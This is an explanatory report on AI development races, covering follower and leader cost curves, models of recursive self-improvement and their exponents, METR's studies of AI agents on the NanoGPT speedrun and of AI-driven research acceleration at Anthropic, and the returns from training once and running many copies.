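### Leaders and followers need different cost curves

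On the earlier cost curve, where the cost doubles at each level, a budget of 64 takes the leader to level 6 and a budget of 8 takes the follower to level 3. If costs fall 4.5-fold a year, as estimated earlier, the follower could reach level 6 for about 30 after six months, or for its original budget of 8 after about 17 months.

If costs fall 4.5-fold over a year for both developers, each moves up 2.2 levels and they remain three levels apart. If the leader's budget also grows 3.5-fold, the gap widens to 4.8 levels. This is the performance effect that Pilz and colleagues describe. The follower can reach last year's frontier cheaply, but to overtake the leader it must pay for capabilities that nobody has reached.

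To catch up without matching the leader's budget, the follower needs savings that the leader doesn't get. It can save by learning from published research, hiring people who know the methods, training on a stronger model's outputs or avoiding experiments that others have shown to fail. To close the three-level gap in the example, it would need to cut its costs to an eighth of the leader's.

Developers that imitate others still have to do much of the work themselves. In Denain and Wu's comparison, the smaller Chinese developers also spent most of their research compute budgets on work other than final training runs.

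A race model therefore needs at least two costs for each level of capability, one for the leader who reaches it first and one for a follower who reproduces it later. The follower's cost should depend on the delay and on how much the follower can learn from others. It should also have a minimum, since even a follower who copies the method perfectly needs chips, data and skilled staff.

Modelers can use the speed at which leads disappear to help set the follower's discount. Zhang and colleagues find that after a release puts a developer ahead of the other leading developers, its capability lead halves in 12 to 17 months. Leads shrink more slowly than this in Sytsma's economic model and faster in Gan's arms-control model. The finding describes well-funded rivals, so a small developer with the same access to ideas would need a larger discount to keep pace.

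## Do diminishing returns survive when AI does AI research?

Returns to compute can keep diminishing while overall progress speeds up. When AI systems do AI research, better systems do more of it, which can make up for ideas becoming harder to find. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. Whether it overcomes diminishing returns depends mainly on two exponents, and the evidence on both is weak.

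### Two opposing exponents

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

When the model is applied to AI, A is efficiency, the amount of cognitive work a system does per unit of compute. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for researchers' productivity. The exponent λ is the return to research effort. It is at most one, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers is fixed, the percentage growth of A slows over time for any β above zero.

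Now suppose that AI does all the research. Doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so labour equals compute times efficiency, or C · A. Substituting this for L gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β). If compute stays fixed, the growth rate rises over time when λ exceeds β and falls when β exceeds λ. For example, if λ is 0.5, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.07, when β is 0.4, and by about 0.93 when β is 0.6.

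The table shows how far efficiency would rise if it started at a pace that triples it in a year.

| Years | β = 0.4, growth accelerates | β = 0.5, growth is constant | β = 0.6, growth slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2× | 3× | 2.8× |
| 3 | 55× | 27× | 17× |
| 5 | 2,900× | 243× | 80× |

The three cases would be hard to distinguish with a year of data, but after five years A is 36 times as large in the first case as in the last. In the accelerating case, the equation implies that A reaches infinity after about nine years.

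Returns to compute diminish in every column. Since λ is 0.5, doubling research compute speeds up progress by only 41 percent.

Comparing λ with β is also not enough to determine whether progress accelerates unless compute is fixed. Suppose research compute grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's total compute has. That alone doubles the growth rate every year, while a tripling of A lowers it by only about 10 percent when β is 0.6. Progress would then accelerate even though β exceeds λ, as long as the developer could keep adding chips at that pace.

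### Estimates of the balance

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how many times software gets twice as good when cumulative research effort doubles. This number corresponds to λ/β, so growth accelerates if it is above one.

A small example shows why one is the threshold. An AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers double its efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two systems. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two systems finish them in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. If it takes six papers, they need three months, and progress slows down.

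| Field | Software doublings per doubling of research effort |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The first five figures come from Epoch AI. For the last, Forethought divided a typical improvement of 28 percent a year by the roughly 7 percent annual growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. It advises readers to treat the result with particular caution. The estimate for image recognition ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, which includes the ratios in both examples above (1.25 and 0.83).

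These figures leave out new capabilities and some improvements made after training, so Forethought raised its best guess to between 1 and 4, then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware. Researchers had increasing compute for experiments during the years these studies cover, so some of the apparent return to their effort may have come from the extra chips. Headcounts are also a poor measure of effort, and the image recognition study measured the cost of training systems rather than running them.

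Even a ratio below one could allow a burst of progress. If the first doubling took a month and the ratio was 0.7, each doubling would take 35 percent longer than the one before, but software would still improve about 30-fold in a little under a year.

Ord objects to extending such equations very far. Each round of the loop takes some time, which Ord calls the generation time, for example to train the model that will do the next round of research. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of rounds fit into any period, and efficiency can't reach infinity by a given date, however large each improvement is. Growth could still be faster than exponential for a while. Ord thinks it plausible that progress would speed up as AI took over the research, settle at a fast but steady exponential rate, and then level off.

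Forethought replies that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. With a 30-fold gain, they could cut training time to a third and use the remaining tenfold gain to build a better system. There would still be a minimum training time, but it would take effect later.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Today people still do part of the research, so the loop is weaker than in Ord's equation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, multiply three quantities to measure its strength:

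- how much algorithms improve when research effort rises
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product exceeds one.

For the first quantity, they count both researchers and experimental compute as research effort. Each has grown about threefold a year, and so has algorithmic efficiency, so the return is about one. This is at the bottom of Forethought's range of 1 to 4, which is based mostly on counts of people.

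For the third, they use a slope of 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for each 2.7-fold increase in compute, or about 15 points for a tenfold increase. Each additional ECI point would therefore have to raise research effort by about 15 percent.

The second quantity is the hardest to measure. Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive, after Claude's score had risen 16 points since early 2025. That is a gain of 9 percent per point, compounded, which makes the product about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. If so, the loop is even weaker.

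This conclusion is sensitive to its inputs. The product would exceed one if algorithms improved more than about sevenfold a year instead of threefold, with everything else unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate of tenfold. The 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and they expect the effect to be growing. If the last four of the 16 points had together doubled productivity, each of those points would have added about 19 percent.

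Cunningham and colleagues' model can also be checked against spending. Earlier research implies that gaining one ECI point is equivalent to having about 15 to 30 percent more compute for running AI researchers. A developer would therefore have to spend at least half its research budget on running them for one point to raise total research effort by 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues found no published data on what share developers spend this way.

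Bottlenecks could weaken the loop as it speeds up. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process's cost fell to zero, total efficiency would only double. Algorithmic progress may also depend on growing compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year for frontier-sized training runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones.

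The loop could also work with only a narrow set of skills. AI might become much better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result, without becoming much better at the work most customers pay for. A race model that uses one number for capability would then overstate how much the loop adds to the prize.

### Agents on the NanoGPT task

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of prediction error as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, people cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. In a July study, METR (2026) compared what people and AI agents achieve on this task for the same money.

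METR estimates that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour, for each 1 percent gain in speed. This cost stayed roughly the same while the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, which implies a β of about zero over that range. Two leading contributors said that remaining ideas were harder to find but that their skills and tools had improved. The cost estimate relies on interviews with those two contributors and AI-generated guesses about how long each contribution took. METR doubts that the cost would stay constant over a wider range.

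The agents' returns diminished much faster than people's. METR had six AI models try to improve on the March 2026 record, with a budget of about $10,000 each. The two oldest models made no improvements that held up when METR repeated the measurements. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 percent faster, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made it about 1 percent faster. At $2,500 per percent, people would have gained about 4 percent for $10,000.

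Opus 4.8 did at least as well as people on budgets up to about $3,300, and GPT-5.5 did so up to about $2,300. The newer models' gains rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of spending, then nearly levelled off in the low thousands of dollars. METR's explanation is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, so they make the easy ones and then run out. A richer developer therefore gains little by running the same agent for longer, though a better model may find improvements that the old one missed.

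The agents may have looked worse than they were because wasteful experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost. METR expects a better setup to lower the cost without raising the best result much. The crossover point also depends heavily on the cost of human work. For Opus 4.8, it falls to $120 if people need $1,000 for each percent and rises to $14,400 if they need $10,000.

The Decoder points out that METR tested none of the newest models available at the time, such as Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. The agents in the study also worked without human help, and people using AI may do better than either alone.

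### How much faster is research already?

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data and about fifteen interviews. It concludes that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

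Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the pace of improvement rose 1.9-fold on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The increase is only 1.4-fold when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

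METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI, so AI makes Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's public estimate in August had been lower: it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version of the same document. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible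 that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

OpenAI has also described how AI speeds up its research, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown at the same time (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI had reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI models for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. They think developers probably still spent much less on running AI for research than on staff and experiments. The increase does not show how much sooner the next model will arrive.

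Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October, although AI wrote most of its production code. But in an interview that The News International covered in November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The situation may have changed since October, or he may have been using the term more broadly.

Researchers can use AI heavily for coding and still speed up their research only a little. If writing code takes 30 percent of the time in a project and AI makes it instant, the project finishes only about 1.4 times as fast, because choosing experiments, waiting for results and interpreting them still take as long as before.

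A doubled pace also doesn't show that progress now sustains its own acceleration, because a better research tool can raise the pace once without causing further increases. To establish that a self-sustaining loop exists, METR or a developer would have to show that the pace keeps rising as models improve, after accounting for growth in staff and compute.

### What a faster leader does to a race

Even if every developer speeds up equally, a follower that stays the same number of months behind falls further behind in capability. A three-month lag is 3.5 ECI points when capability grows by 14 points a year, and 7 points at twice that pace. Under the earlier demand estimates, this would raise the leader's usage at equal prices from twice the follower's to about four times.

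The leader's advantage can also help it progress faster. Suppose two developers start with the same efficiency, AI does all their research, and neither learns from the other. The leader has twice the follower's compute, λ is 0.5, and the follower's efficiency initially grows at a rate that would triple it in a year.

| β | Leader's efficiency relative to follower's after 5 years | In the long run |
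|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1,100 : 1 | No limit |
| 0.6 | 3.9 : 1 | 32 : 1 |
| 1 | 1.7 : 1 | 2 : 1 |

The lead widens in all three rows, although returns to compute diminish in each. When β exceeds λ, the lead has a ceiling equal to the ratio of the two developers' compute raised to the power λ/(β − λ). When λ exceeds β, the lead has no ceiling in this equation.

Imitation works against this. If two developers have equal compute, λ exceeds β by 0.1 and efficiency triples every year, a small lead grows by about 11 percent a year. But Zhang and colleagues found that leads among well-funded developers halve in 12 to 17 months, which is a much larger effect.

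The balance between the loop and imitation changes if research becomes much faster but imitation does not. With the same exponents, the loop would match imitation once software efficiency doubled every five to seven weeks. Forethought roughly guesses that efficiency would double every month or two shortly after AI takes over all the research. In Sytsma's RAND model, a loop that outruns imitation corresponds to a positive λx.

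Imitation might also speed up, since followers can use AI to reproduce published results. If the leader sells its best model, rivals can use it for their own research, and only their smaller supply of compute holds them back. If the leader keeps the model for internal use, it also keeps the gain in research speed. Anthropic has already acted to protect this kind of advantage. It told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

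### Training once and running many copies

AI has another source of increasing returns that doesn't require AI to do any research. A developer trains a model once and can then run as many copies as its chips allow. In an article on this "train-once-deploy-many" property, Epoch AI describes output as proportional to

I · T^c

I is the compute used to run the model, and T is the compute used to train it. Running twice as many copies doubles output. More training makes each copy more productive, and c measures the strength of this effect. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty.

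Suppose a developer uses 10^26 FLOP for training and the same amount for running copies. If c is 1, doubling either amount doubles output, so doubling both quadruples output with twice the total compute.

This effect persists even if returns to training diminish. If c is 0.5, doubling training compute alone raises output by 41 percent, but doubling both kinds of compute multiplies it by 2.8. Doubling both more than doubles output for any c above zero, because the exponents on I and T add up to more than one.

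This gives large developers an advantage. When c is 1, a developer with half of a rival's compute produces a quarter of the rival's output, so two such developers together produce only half as much as the rival. They produce less because each has to train its own model and has only enough compute for half as much training.

Epoch AI expects the relationship to hold only over a limited range. Developers can typically trade training compute for running compute across a few orders of magnitude, and beyond some point more training no longer improves performance on a given task.

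Increasing returns in output may also disappear when measured in revenue, because selling more output can lower its price. Suppose customers buy four times as much only if the price halves. A developer that doubles its compute and quadruples its output then doubles its revenue, so its returns in revenue are constant.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the wider economy, includes the choice between training larger models and running more copies. But a single planner invests for the whole economy, so it can't show whether these returns would drive smaller developers out of a race. A race model could include these returns by letting each developer divide its compute between training and running copies, with a price that falls as total output grows.
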